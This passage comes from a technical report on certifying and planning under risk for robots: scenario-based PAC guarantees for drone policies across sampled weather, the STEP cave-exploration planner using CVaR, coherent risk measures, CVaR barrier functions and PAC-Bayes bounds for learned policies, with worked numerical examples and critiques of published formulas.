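| One policy from the 200 samples | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.077 |

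(These success levels are lower than the drone's actual chance of arriving, because Rickard and colleagues add a discount factor that gives late arrivals less weight.)

A policy made for one day's wind misses the promised level on about three quarters of other days. This is consistent with the guarantee of Badings and colleagues, which does not cover using one policy for all days. The effect of a mismatch also depends on the system. In a small model of a consensus protocol, in which computers have to agree on a value, using a policy made for another environment raised the measured risk only from 0.4% to 0.8%.

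The interval MDP gives a very low success level because its adversary can choose the worst value of every transition separately. Rickard and colleagues point out that wind might push the drone into an obstacle on the left or one on the right, but is unlikely to do both. The single policy based on whole environments avoids this problem and triples the success level. It took almost 24 hours to compute, compared with four minutes for the interval MDP.

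The bound of 0.245 for the single policy is weak and depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The theorem concerns the optimal solution, but Rickard and colleagues have not proved that their search reaches it. They also assume that the support samples alone would lead to the same solution as all 200.

A verification set removes both difficulties. If the designer tests the finished policy in 200 new environments and takes the lowest success probability as λ, the simple formula (1 − ε)^N gives ε = 0.056 at the same confidence, however the designer found the policy. The new λ would probably be lower than 0.195, because the search had adapted the policy to the original 200 days. The measured risk of 7.7% reflects this adaptation, since the expected risk would be only 1 in 201, or 0.5%, if λ came from the worst of 200 new environments.

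### Environments known only from test flights

All these calculations use the exact transition probabilities of every sampled environment. A designer who can only fly the drone, or run a simulator without access to its internals, has to estimate them. In 2025, Schnitzer and colleagues published a method for this case that certifies the finished policy on a separate verification set. The designer can therefore use any method to find the policy, including reinforcement learning that concentrates on the worst environments.

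In each verification environment, the designer records trajectories and learns an interval MDP, as for the rover. The worst case over its intervals gives a lower bound Lᵢ on the policy's success probability in environment i. Each Lᵢ exceeds the true value with probability at most γ. The certified level is the smallest of the N bounds.

The result can now be wrong because the verification set contains too few bad environments or because some of the bounds Lᵢ are wrong. Allowing for one wrong bound uses much less of the permitted error than requiring all N bounds to be right. If γ is 0.0001 and N is 300, at least one bound may be wrong with a probability of 3%, which already exceeds an overall error of 1%. The probability that more than one is wrong is only 0.04%.

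The proof works by counting. Suppose at most m bounds are wrong. In the other N − m environments, the true success probability is at least Lᵢ, and therefore at least the certified level. At most m of the sampled environments can then have a true value below that level. If more than a share ε of all possible environments were below it, a sample of N with so few of them would be unlikely. Adding the probabilities of the two errors gives a condition for ε:

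Σ_{i>m} C(N, i) γ^i (1 − γ)^(N−i) + Σ_{i≤m} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ η

The first sum is the probability that more than m bounds are wrong. The second is the probability that at most m sampled environments come from the worst share ε. The designer can pick the m that gives the smallest ε, since the condition does not involve the test results. The resulting PAC guarantee covers both the unknown distribution of environments and the errors in the learned models.

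For the drone, Schnitzer and colleagues used 300 verification environments. The policy's true success probability in the worst of them was 0.7110, and the certified level was 0.7100. Estimating the transition probabilities from trajectories therefore lowered the level by 0.001. The bound on ε was 0.027. It would have been 0.015 at 99% confidence if the 300 environments had been known exactly.

The measured risk was 0.003, nine times lower than the bound. Most of this gap arises because the bound has to hold for 99% of possible verification sets, while the average risk over those sets is much lower. On average, a new environment is worse than all 300 tested ones with probability 1/301, or 0.0033, because it is equally likely to take any rank among the 301.

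The guarantee still allows many failed flights. If the drone fails in 29% of flights in the environments that meet the level and in every flight in the others, it fails in 31% of flights overall.

The designer could also bring the bound closer to 0.015 by requiring higher confidence in the learned models. With γ = 0.00001, the probability that any of the 300 bounds is wrong is 0.3%, so m can be 0, and ε is 0.016. For a model with 56,568 transitions, the size that Rickard and colleagues used, the intervals would be only about 5% wider, which seems worthwhile when trajectories are easy to collect.

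Since the policy is fixed during verification, the designer could skip the interval MDP and count successful flights in each environment. If the success probability is near 0.71, a lower bound within 0.001 of the true value at γ = 0.0001 would take almost three million flights per environment. A margin of 0.05 would take about 1,100, but all of them must take place in the same environment, which is practical only in a simulator because real weather cannot be repeated on demand.

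### Discarding the worst environments

One freak storm among the 300 verification days can determine the certified level. To avoid this, the designer can discard the k environments with the lowest bounds and certify the lowest remaining bound. This raises both the certified level and the share of new environments that may fall below it.

The scenario approach has a general theorem for this trade. For a convex problem with d unknowns and k discarded samples, the condition for ε becomes

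C(k + d − 1, k) · Σ_{i ≤ k+d−1} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ η

The factor in front accounts for the different sets of samples the designer could have discarded. For a finished policy, only the level is unknown, so d = 1 and the factor is 1. When the environments are known only from trajectories, the counting argument for wrong bounds still applies, with k + m in place of m in the second sum. The table gives the resulting ε for 300 environments at 99% confidence. The last column assumes γ = 0.0001 and m = 1.

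| Discarded environments k | ε if environments are known exactly | ε if they are learned from trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.048 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.071 |

The published bound for the drone is 0.027, somewhat higher than the 0.022 in this example, because the value depends on γ and m. Learning the environments increases ε proportionally less as k grows, from almost half without discarding to less than a tenth at k = 10.

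The benefit of discarding environments depends on how much worse the worst ones are than the rest. If the five worst days have success probabilities of 0.2 and the sixth has 0.7, discarding the five gives a bound that describes the drone much better, and the operator might keep it on the ground in such weather. If the probabilities rise smoothly from 0.71 to 0.73, discarding the five triples ε for little gain. The designer has to either choose k before seeing the bounds or divide the permitted 1% error among all the values of k considered.

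All of this assumes that future days come from the same distribution as the verification days. A change in the climate or a move to another valley would break that assumption.

### Why two known environments are already hard

Certifying a policy is easier than finding a good one for several environments at once. Finding one is hard even if there are only two environments and the designer knows both exactly.

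One reason is memory, which also helped the rover with one dead link. Suppose the drone must choose between a western and an eastern gap in a ridge. On one kind of day, it gets through the western gap with probability 0.9 and the eastern gap with probability 0.2, and on the other kind the probabilities are swapped. A drone that always takes the same gap succeeds with probability 0.2 in its worse environment, and choosing by coin toss raises this to 0.55.

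The drone can do better if it can hover first and notice which way it drifts. If the drift points to the better gap with probability 0.8, following one observation succeeds with probability 0.76, and following the majority of three succeeds with probability 0.83. With more observations the success probability approaches 0.9 but never reaches it, so no policy with finite memory is optimal. Rickard and colleagues cite a general result that optimal policies for several environments can need infinite memory. They decided against such policies because a policy that learns to recognise its 200 training days may do badly on a new one.

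If the drone has no memory, the timing of its coin toss also matters. Suppose there are two ridges in a row, and on any given day the sheltered gap is on the same side of both. The drone crosses only if it picks the sheltered gap twice. If it tosses one coin before take-off and keeps to that side, it succeeds with probability 0.5 in either environment. If it tosses a new coin at each ridge, it succeeds with probability 0.25, and no other choice of probabilities at the two ridges gives a better worst case. In an ordinary MDP with one known environment, the two ways of randomising are equally good.

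A policy that randomizes only once, at the start, is a mixture of deterministic policies. Finding the best mixture is a standard problem in game theory, in which the designer plays against an adversary who picks the environment. The difficulty is the number of deterministic policies, which is about 10^46 for the smallest realistic benchmark of Rickard and colleagues and has almost 6,000 digits for the drone. Their solver for this game finished only on a toy model with four states.

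Policies that choose at random at every step are easier to represent, but a search that improves them gradually can get stuck. If the drone in the example always flies west, it never succeeds on days when the shelter is in the east. Changing its behaviour at only one of the ridges does not help, so the search has no direction in which to improve the policy. Rickard and colleagues' method starts from a policy with equal probabilities, which avoids this particular problem, but their convergence results are numerical.

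### Exact synthesis for a finite family

For a finite list of environments, an exact search can determine whether there is a suitable policy that uses no memory or a fixed amount of it. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking*, combine a model checker with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical constraints. This problem is harder than ordinary planning because one policy must perform well enough in every environment.

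The solver fixes the policy's choices one at a time. After each choice, the model checker calculates the best performance that any completion of the partial policy could achieve. If even this is below the required level, the solver rules out all the completions, along with any other policies that share the choices responsible for the failure. Once it has a complete policy, it searches for an environment in which that policy fails. If it finds one, it adds this environment to its constraints and continues. The search ends with a policy that works in every environment or a proof that no such policy exists.

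The method can also require the policy to fit into a small decision tree that a person can read. Heck and colleagues tested this combination on 112 problems, with a limit of 30 minutes each, and solved 77. No earlier tool could handle such problems, so they wrote a baseline that encodes each problem as one large set of equations. The baseline solved 24.

In one problem, a robot has to collect four rocks on a 6 × 6 grid without knowing where they are, and each environment is a different arrangement of the rocks. A single policy for all arrangements was known to exist, but the algorithm in an earlier study could not find it. Heck and colleagues found one, a tree with only five nodes. The robot slips to the left in 10% of its moves, and the tree uses these slips to send it along a spiral that eventually visits every cell.

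The result is exact for the environments on the list but does not cover others. If the list is a random sample, however, a small policy makes a guarantee for new environments easier to obtain, because there are fewer possible policies to choose from. Suppose the solver chooses among a million possible trees and finds one that reaches a fixed success level in all 912 sampled environments. With 99% confidence, that tree reaches the level in at least 98% of new environments, because the probability that any tree falling short of 98% would pass the same test is at most 1%. This guarantee needs no separate verification set. If the designer can obtain more environments, testing the chosen tree on 228 fresh ones is enough for the same guarantee, provided it reaches the level in all of them.

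### How many random tests reveal several weaknesses

A drone usually has to meet more than one requirement, such as arriving with a certain probability, keeping a reserve of battery charge and staying away from houses. It may violate one requirement in some environments and several in others. An engineer who samples environments at random to find these violations needs to know when to stop sampling.

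Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*, give a simple rule. Let qⱼ be the probability that a random environment violates requirement j. After k independent tests, the engineer has seen no violation of this requirement with probability (1 − qⱼ)^k. The expected number of undiscovered weaknesses is therefore

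Σⱼ wⱼ (1 − qⱼ)^k

where the weight wⱼ is 1, or less for a requirement that matters less. The engineer stops at the first k for which the sum is below a chosen target.

For two requirements violated in 25% and 40% of environments, the sum is 0.117 after eight tests and 0.085 after nine, so meeting a target of 0.1 takes nine tests. With weights of 1, the probability that any weakness remains undiscovered is then also below 0.1. Applying the rule does not require knowing how often the same environment violates both requirements, because expected values add whether or not the events overlap.

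Chi and colleagues analyse each requirement under its own extreme policy, so this rule does not evaluate one particular policy. If a requirement limits the highest possible probability of an error, a violation means that some policy breaks the limit. If it limits the lowest possible expected number of steps, a violation means that even the fastest policy exceeds the limit.

Checking a requirement exactly in every test environment can take a lot of computation, so Chi and colleagues add a fast filter. They calculate the exact value of each requirement at some sampled parameter settings and fit a polynomial to these values. They then shift the polynomial in the unsafe direction by the largest error of the fit. The model checker runs only on tests in the candidate region, where the shifted polynomial violates the requirement. In the experiments, this reduced the number of exact checks during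 random testing from 1,280–3,200 per benchmark to 131–320.

The scenario approach can certify such a fit. If the engineer chooses the polynomial with the smallest possible maximum error, a theorem limits the share of settings at which the true error exceeds this maximum. Chi and colleagues did not use this version in their main experiments because they found that it can overfit at the sample sizes the theorem requires, producing polynomials with large coefficients. They added a penalty on large coefficients, which made the fit faster and on average more accurate, but the theorem does not cover the penalised fit.

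They therefore certified the candidate regions separately. After fixing all the regions, they drew 256 new parameter settings and checked every requirement exactly at each one. For 27 of the 28 requirements, no violation lay outside the candidate region, which gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the share of missed violations. The remaining requirement had one missed violation, which raises its bound to 4.1%. All these bounds, and the lower bounds on the probability of finding a violation, hold together with 97.5% confidence. At the settings used in the experiments, the theorem guarantees only that the regions miss violations in at most 20% of environments, so the separate check gives a much stronger guarantee.

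The check also avoids a flaw in the theory. A theorem by Chi and colleagues combines the errors of the fit and of random testing. It uses the probability of hitting the candidate region as qⱼ and adds the share of violations that the region may miss. But a test can hit the candidate region without hitting a violation. Suppose violations occur in 1% of environments, and the candidate region contains all of them but covers 50% of environments. After ten tests, the formula gives a 0.1% probability that the weakness remains undiscovered, while the true probability is 90%. False alarms were common in the experiments and made up 43% of all settings for one requirement. The stopping rule in the experiments is still sound because it replaces qⱼ with a lower bound on the probability of a confirmed violation, taken from the 256 exact checks.

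With these lower bounds and a target of 0.1, the rule required only 9 to 13 tests, depending on the benchmark, because violations were common. Each requirement failed at 34% to 45% of the sampled settings. For a weakness that affects one environment in a thousand, the same target would take about 2,300 tests, and 256 exact checks would probably not detect it. The rule also cannot reach the target if a requirement with a weight of 1 has no violations, because its term in the sum never shrinks.

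By the time the engineer knows the budget, the 256 exact checks have already found at least 88 violations of each requirement. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that someone who only wants one example of each weakness can search the candidate regions directly. A budget is more useful when the later tests require far more resources than a run of the model checker, as real flights do. The experiments did not include such a case. They used ten communication protocols and similar algorithms, with parameters drawn uniformly from fixed ranges. For a drone, the engineer would have to draw the test days from a realistic distribution of weather, because the probabilities qⱼ, and therefore the budget, depend on that distribution.

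## Robots exploring caves: tail risk in route planning and control

The drone's designer could sample the weather from past records before the first flight, but a robot in an unmapped cave has no such records. It works in one fixed environment, and most of its uncertainty comes from sensing that environment imperfectly.

STEP (Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning) is a planner for such robots. A team from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Caltech developed it for the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The competition's final course combined tunnel, urban and cave sections. *STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version of the planner, and a longer paper with the same short title (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the version used in the final. The planner ran on the wheeled Clearpath Husky and the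 four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot. Both papers use the opposite convention for the risk level from this report, so their 0.9 is α = 0.1 here.

### From laser scans to an uncertain cost

Laser scanners on the robot measure the distance to surrounding surfaces and produce a cloud of points. STEP merges recent clouds, separates the ground from walls and ceilings, and divides the ground into a grid of patches. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, estimates the height of each patch and the uncertainty of that estimate.

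STEP uses this map to calculate several risk factors for each patch, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, the height difference from neighbouring patches, the slope and the danger of slipping. Sudden drops are harder to detect because they appear only as gaps in the point cloud, and a gap may also mean the scanner has not covered the spot yet. These unscanned gaps caused false alarms when a robot turned a corner into a new room. The 2023 version therefore marks a gap as a drop only after the robot has had a clear view of it from sufficiently different positions. If the surrounding reflections are weak, it marks the gap as water.

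Distance also limits what the scans can detect. The Husky has 10 cm of ground clearance, and detecting a 10 cm step from 100 m away would require knowing the robot's orientation to within 0.06 degrees. STEP adjusts its detection thresholds for distance to avoid false detections.

Each risk factor has a mean and a variance, and the cost R of a patch is a weighted average of the factors. Fan and colleagues assume that the factors are independent and normally distributed. R is then also normal, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its CVaR has a simple formula:

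CVaR_α(R) = μ + σ φ(z)/α

Here z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and φ(z) is the standard normal density at z. At α = 0.1, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the CVaR is μ + 1.755σ.

The independence assumption can make σ too small. If four factors have equal weights and a standard deviation of 0.2 each, independence gives σ = 0.1. But an error in the robot's estimated position can distort the slope, the step height and the distance to obstacles at once. If all four errors are perfectly correlated, σ is 0.2, and the formula adds 0.18 to the mean instead of 0.35.

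### How α changes the route

The CVaR values of all the patches form a risk map. Suppose a narrow doorway has a mean cost of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the planner treats any patch with a CVaR above 0.5 as an obstacle. The doorway's CVaR is 0.33 at α = 0.9, 0.42 at α = 0.5 and 0.56 at α = 0.1, so it counts as an obstacle only at the last of these. If the robot comes closer and better scans reduce the standard deviation to 0.1, the CVaR at α = 0.1 falls to 0.48 and the planner can route through the doorway again.

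To find a route, STEP adds up the CVaRs of the patches along it, plus a small penalty for distance. In the following example, a short route crosses eight patches and a detour crosses sixteen. Every patch has a mean cost of 0.1, but the standard deviation is 0.1 on the short route, which the robot has barely seen, and 0.01 on the detour. The table leaves out the distance penalty.

| α | Multiplier of σ | Short route | Detour | Chosen route |
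|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.109 | 0.89 | 1.62 | short |
| 0.5 | 0.798 | 1.44 | 1.73 | short |
| 0.1 | 1.755 | 2.20 | 1.88 | detour |
| 0.05 | 2.063 | 2.45 | 1.93 | detour |

The choice changes at α ≈ 0.26. Below that, the robot accepts twice the average cost to avoid ground it knows little about.

The search uses A*, an algorithm that finds the lowest-cost route as long as its estimate of the remaining cost is never too high. The published formulas break this condition because they square the length of each step when calculating the route's cost, but square the whole distance to the goal when estimating the remaining cost. For a goal 10 m away, reached in ten 1 m steps, the distance penalty is 10 units and the estimate is 100. If the software follows these formulas, the search may miss the lowest-cost route. Using unsquared distances in both places would solve the problem.

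### A controller that replans under risk constraints

The route does not account for the robot's speed, orientation or turning ability. A second planner handles these with model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then replans from the new position.

In each round, STEP compares candidate movements from a library that includes the previous plan, braking, following the route, U-turns and random variations. It starts with the best-scoring candidate and improves it by solving a series of quadratic programs, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly. The constraints limit acceleration, speed, tilt and the CVaR of each planned position. STEP represents patches above the CVaR limit as polygons that the robot's outline must not touch. Mapping and planning together typically used about one core of an ordinary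 processor.

Dixit and colleagues want the robot to slow down on risky ground, but their constraint, as printed, sets the speed limit to a constant times the CVaR, which would let the robot drive faster where the risk is higher.

If a plan meets the CVaR constraint, the CVaR at each planned position is within the limit under the assumed cost distribution, apart from errors in the linear approximations. For a normal cost and α = 0.1, a patch whose CVaR is exactly at the limit has a 4% chance that its cost will exceed the limit. The constraint applies to each patch separately, so over 20 such patches with independent costs, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is 55%. In their survey, Akella and colleagues point to an alternative that constrains the CVaR of the worst moment of the whole planned movement.

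MPC can also lead a robot into a dead end, because a plan may satisfy all constraints for the next few seconds but end where no permitted plan exists. A controller is recursively feasible if having a permitted plan now ensures that it will have one at the next step. The usual proof requires every plan to end in a state where the robot can safely remain, such as standing still on firm ground. At the next step, the robot can follow the rest of the old plan and stay there. Akella and colleagues list several risk-aware controllers with feasibility proofs. One of them limits the EVaR of collisions with moving obstacles and, under its model's assumptions, guarantees that the robot reaches all its waypoints in finite time.

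STEP has no such proof, and one would be hard to give because a new scan can raise the estimated risk of ground that the old plan relied on. Instead, the optimiser is allowed to break the constraints on speed, tilt and position, with a penalty for doing so. If the optimiser still finds no good plan, STEP takes the best-scoring movement in the library that avoids a collision, or brakes as hard as possible if there is none. A trapped robot can also raise α step by step until a route opens. These measures are sensible, since a robot that stays stuck has failed anyway, but the original risk limit no longer holds while they are in use.

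### Simulated and field tests

Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations on random maps, each with a goal 8 m away, and compared risk levels (α) between 0.05 and 0.95. At α = 0.95 the paths were usually shorter, but they more often crossed patches with risk above about 0.3. At α = 0.05 the robot made long detours. The simulated robot always knew its exact position and followed its path perfectly. They compared distance and the highest risk along the path, but not crashes or missed goals, so the results do not show whether the detours prevented failures.

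In the field, Spot travelled 420 m through a California lava tube in 24 minutes, about 0.3 m/s, covering 1,205 m² of rough ground and reaching every goal it received. A Husky explored two levels of an abandoned subway measuring roughly 200 m by 100 m. An earlier planner by the same group, which ignored uncertainty, had often switched back and forth between plans because sensor noise made obstacles appear and disappear.

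Dixit and colleagues describe six difficult areas from the final of the Subterranean Challenge, including office corridors about 1.5 m wide, a stairway behind a narrow door and a cave opening that people would have to crawl through. They report that the robots planned safe paths through all six, but not how many attempts or failures there were. The field tests show that the method works on real robots in real time, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Even 149 independent runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 2%.

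None of these tests gives a failure rate for each α, so the evidence that caution can do harm is indirect. On the subway maps, lower values of α closed narrow openings, enlarged obstacles and heavily penalized unknown areas. A robot that avoids an area because it has seen too little of it never gets the scans that would show it is safe. STEP also uses nested CVaR, and in the earlier shop example a nested policy did worse in the worst tenth of runs than one that ignored risk.

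### Majumdar and Pavone's case for coherent measures

STEP uses CVaR partly because it satisfies the axioms that Majumdar and Pavone proposed for risk measures in robotics. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the robot's possible costs, Z. The risk ρ(Z) is the size of this deposit, and each axiom is a rule that a sensible agency would follow.

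| Axiom | Rule for the deposit |
|---|---|
| Monetary costs | All costs are in money, so the deposit has a concrete meaning. |
| Monotonicity | If one car costs less than another in both sun and rain, its deposit is no higher. |
| Translation invariance | A fixed fee of $100 raises the deposit by exactly $100. |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every possible cost doubles the deposit. |
| Subadditivity | Two robots need at most the sum of their separate deposits, since one may succeed where the other fails. |
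| Comonotone additivity | Two robots whose costs always rise and fall together get no such discount. |
| Law invariance | Two tasks with the same distribution of costs need the same deposit. |

A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies monotonicity, translation invariance, positive homogeneity and subadditivity. Coherent measures that also satisfy comonotone additivity and law invariance form a narrower class, the distortion risk measures. Every distortion risk measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different risk levels, which range from the worst case (α = 0) to the mean (α = 1). The EVaR is coherent but violates comonotone additivity, so it falls outside the class that Majumdar and Pavone recommend.

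STEP's route total is the sum of the patches' CVaRs. Because CVaR is subadditive, this sum is never lower than the static CVaR of the whole route's cost, however the patches depend on each other. The two are equal, by comonotone additivity, if all the costs rise and fall together, for example because of one shared position error. If the patches are independent, many errors cancel out. The short route in the example then has a static CVaR of 1.30 at α = 0.1, compared with 1.67 for the detour, and the robot should take the short route unless α is below about 0.0013.

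Majumdar and Pavone are less sure about the axioms on combined costs for low-level control. A humanoid robot might have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target. The robot cannot do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of two separate deposits would mean.

### Probability limits, cost scales and the choice of α

Many engineers prefer chance constraints because "at most a 4% chance of exceeding the limit" is easier to explain than an average over the worst tenth of outcomes. Majumdar and Pavone agree that chance constraints suit events that either happen or do not, such as collisions. If a collision counts as a loss of 1 and has probability p below α, the CVaR is p/α, so limiting the CVaR is the same as limiting p. The CVaR is more useful when failures differ in severity, because a chance constraint does not distinguish a scratched bumper from a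 fall down a shaft.

STEP makes little use of this advantage. For a normal cost, μ + 1.755σ is both the CVaR at α = 0.1 and the VaR at about 0.04, so replacing one with the other would leave every map and route unchanged. The choice would matter only if STEP used the actual shape of the cost distribution.

Another objection is that the cost scale is arbitrary. Suppose one route costs 0.5 for certain, and another costs 0.9 with probability 0.05 and nothing otherwise. At α = 0.1, the second route has the lower CVaR, 0.45 against 0.5. If the designer squares all costs, the CVaRs become 0.25 for the first route and 0.405 for the second, so the first is better. The VaR would rank the routes the same way on both scales. Majumdar and Pavone propose measuring costs in money, which fixes the scale. This works well for a delivery company that knows the price of a robot and of an hour's delay, but STEP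 uses a weighted average of slopes, steps and other hazards, which has no natural unit. The objection applies equally to the expected cost, so it is a reason to choose the scale carefully, not to go back to averages.

No axiom determines α either. Majumdar and Pavone leave the choice of measure open and suggest learning it from how people judge risks in the same application. STEP's operators set α according to the robot's role in the mission. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) proposes a risk level that adapts to the situation.

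The dual form offers a more principled way to choose α, because minimising the CVaR also protects against underestimating probabilities by a factor of up to 1/α. If drops on past missions were up to four times as common as the map predicted, α = 0.25 would cover that error. How much risk to accept once the probabilities are right is a separate choice, which depends on what the mission is worth.

### Barrier functions in fast control loops

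A walking robot must correct its steps faster than a full planner can run. One solution is a safety filter like that of the wheeled robots on the shared floor, which corrects another controller's commands using a barrier function h that is positive when the robot is safe. Ahmadi, Xiong and Ames (2020), in *Risk-Averse Planning via CVaR Barrier Functions*, extend the idea to tail risk. With −h as the cost, their condition is

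CVaR_α(−h(x_{t+1})) ≤ −γ h(x_t)

where x_t is the state at step t and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to a wall and γ = 0.5, the average distance in the worst tenth of outcomes may shrink by at most half in one step. At every step, the filter chooses the command closest to the original one that satisfies this condition.

The safety proof applies the condition repeatedly. By monotonicity and positive homogeneity, the nested CVaR of −h is at most −γ²h(x₀) after two steps and at most −γᵗh(x₀) after t steps. This bound is never positive if the robot starts in a safe state, so the robot remains safe in the sense of nested CVaR. The proof requires that, at every step, some permitted command satisfies the condition.

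Ahmadi and colleagues tested the filter in a detailed simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot, with a wall 1 m ahead. With the original controller, the robot walked into the wall. A nearly risk-neutral filter with α = 0.999 stopped the robot at the wall but still let it cross the safety limit. With α = 0.1, the robot kept its distance from the wall. Akella and colleagues also describe a laboratory experiment in which the filter kept the real Cassie between two boundaries as it followed a winding path.

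The two filters behave differently because they add different margins to the barrier condition. In the robot's linear model, the error adds to the predicted position, so by translation invariance the CVaR condition is an ordinary barrier condition plus a fixed margin. If the error is uniform between −5 and 5 cm, the margin is 4.5 cm at α = 0.1 and almost zero at α = 0.999. When the original controller keeps pushing forward and γ = 0.5, the robot settles at an average of 9 cm from the wall with the first margin, but at the wall itself with the second, where it crosses the line about half the time.

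The paper's formula for the CVaR uses h where it should use −h, so it averages the best outcomes instead of the worst. A solver could satisfy the printed constraint just by raising the trial threshold. With the correct sign, the problem for a linear model is a plain quadratic program and does not need the more complicated method that Ahmadi and colleagues use, which may find only a local solution.

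From a safe state, the condition guarantees only that the probability of leaving the safe set in the next step is below α. At α = 0.1, a robot could satisfy it and still have an almost 88% chance of leaving the set within 20 steps. The filter also depends on the assumed errors. Ahmadi and colleagues took the range of errors from several hours of simulated walking and assumed that all sampled errors within it were equally likely.

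### Constraints that hold for many distributions

A designer who does not trust the assumed distribution can require the constraint to hold for a whole set of distributions. One such set contains every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation. In the dual form of the CVaR, the adversary's weights lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. The increase in the mean cost is the covariance between weights and costs, which is at most the product of their standard deviations. The standard deviation of the weights is largest when they are 1/α for a fraction α of outcomes and 0 for the rest. This gives the bound

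CVaR_α(Z) ≤ μ + σ √((1 − α)/α)

At α = 0.1, the bound multiplies σ by 3, while the formula for normal costs multiplies it by 1.755. Suppose a patch costs 0.1, or 1 if it hides a drop, which has probability 0.05. The mean cost is then 0.145 and the standard deviation is 0.196. At α = 0.05, the true CVaR is 1. The bound gives exactly this value, but the normal formula gives only 0.55. Replacing one constant in STEP's formula would therefore remove the assumption of normal costs, but the planner would take more detours and treat more doorways as closed.

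Another common set contains all distributions within a given Wasserstein distance r of the sampled one. This distance is how far outcomes have to move on average to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary does the most damage by moving only the worst fraction α of outcomes, each by r/α, which raises the CVaR by the same amount. If a robot's distance to an obstacle may be wrong by 1 cm on average, the safety margin has to grow by 10 cm at α = 0.1 and by 1 m at α = 0.01. Unlike reweighting, this method also covers outcomes that never appeared in the data.

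Akella and colleagues describe predictive controllers that use Wasserstein constraints on the CVaR and have guarantees for new data. These guarantees hold only if the radius r is large enough for the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution. With a small sample or a very low α, the safety margin may become so large that no route remains.

### Errors in the perceived cost

All these constraints use a distribution calculated from sensor data, but satisfying them does not show that the distribution is right. *ProTrav* (Zuo, Prágr and colleagues, 2026) identifies a common source of error. Many planners average the possible ground heights, then calculate slopes and steps from the average surface. Suppose an unseen patch is equally likely to be 10 cm higher or 10 cm lower than its neighbour. The average surface is flat, but the robot will meet a 10 cm step in either case.

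ProTrav instead generates many complete surfaces that fit the scans and calculates the cost of each. Sampling whole surfaces preserves the relation between neighbouring heights. If two patches have independent height errors of 5 cm, the step between them has an error of about 7 cm, but if they share the same error, the errors cancel and the step is exact. Zuo and colleagues summarise the sampled costs as the mean plus 1.645 standard deviations, although they note that the distribution is generally not normal. They could calculate the CVaR directly from the same samples. In simulation, robots using ProTrav reached their goals in more than 90% of runs, compared with fewer than 40% for a baseline.

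Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that STEP's cost also does not depend on the robot's speed or predict moving objects, such as falling debris or rubble that shifts under the robot. *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) uses a cost that depends on the robot's angle of approach and multiplies the cost's CVaR by the speed. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, train a network to fill in unseen parts of the map and predict a distribution of costs. In their field tests, combining the two led to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving. Better perception can therefore make a robot both safer and faster, whereas lowering α in the STEP simulations made the robot's paths longer.

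Engineers can check part of the perceived distribution by comparing predictions with measurements such as tilt, slip and vibration. If the predictions are right, the measured cost should exceed the predicted VaR at α = 0.1 on about a tenth of patches. However, the robot only measures the patches it drives over, which the planner selects for their low estimated risk. As in the search among 459 controllers, this selection favours patches whose risk the robot has underestimated, so measured costs may exceed the VaR on more than a tenth of these patches even if the predictions are right on average across the whole map. The check also provides little evidence about the patches the robot avoided.

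## Learned robot policies in places they were not trained in

The cave robots plan routes from an explicit map and a cost formula. Many newer robots instead follow a learned policy, often a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions. Such a policy may do well in every training environment only because it has adapted to those environments. Designers usually check for this by testing the policy elsewhere, but *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses the training data to derive a guarantee on how well a policy will perform in new environments.

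### A bound from the training courses

One of the robots in the study is a small drone that has to fly between obstacles. The designer generates N random obstacle courses and simulates candidate policies on all of them. Each flight costs 1 if the drone crashes and 0 otherwise. Before seeing any courses, the designer chooses a prior P₀, which is a probability distribution over policies. Training then produces a second distribution P, and the drone draws its policy at random from P. With confidence 1 − η over the draw of the training courses,

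C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( (D + ln(2√N/η)) / (2N) )

C(P) is the average cost on new courses, and Ĉ(P) is the average cost on the training courses. D is the relative entropy of P with respect to P₀, which measures how far training has moved the policy from the prior. The logarithm accounts for the required confidence, and dividing by 2N makes the added term shrink as the number of courses grows.

With 1,000 courses, D = 10 and 99% confidence, the logarithm is 8.75. The added term is √(18.75/2,000), or about 0.097, so a policy that crashes on 5% of the training courses has a guaranteed average crash rate of at most 14.7% on new ones.

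The bound holds for every P at once, so the designer can choose P after seeing the costs. D corrects for that choice; the search among 459 controllers had no such correction. If the prior gives equal weight to 50 policies, picking one of them makes D equal to ln 50, or about 3.9. For a neural network with a normal prior on each weight, shifting the mean of one weight by one prior standard deviation adds 0.5 to D, so a D of 10 corresponds to shifting 20 weights this way. Fixing every weight would make D infinite, so the weights have to remain random.

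Majumdar and colleagues use the formula above for training and a tighter version for the final guarantee. The tighter version limits the relative entropy between two Bernoulli distributions, with failure rates Ĉ(P) and C(P), to at most (D + ln(2√N/η))/N. In the example, it lowers the bound on the crash rate from 14.7% to 10.4%. With no crashes in training, the bound would be 1.9% instead of 9.7%.

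### Simulated courses and 20 real flights

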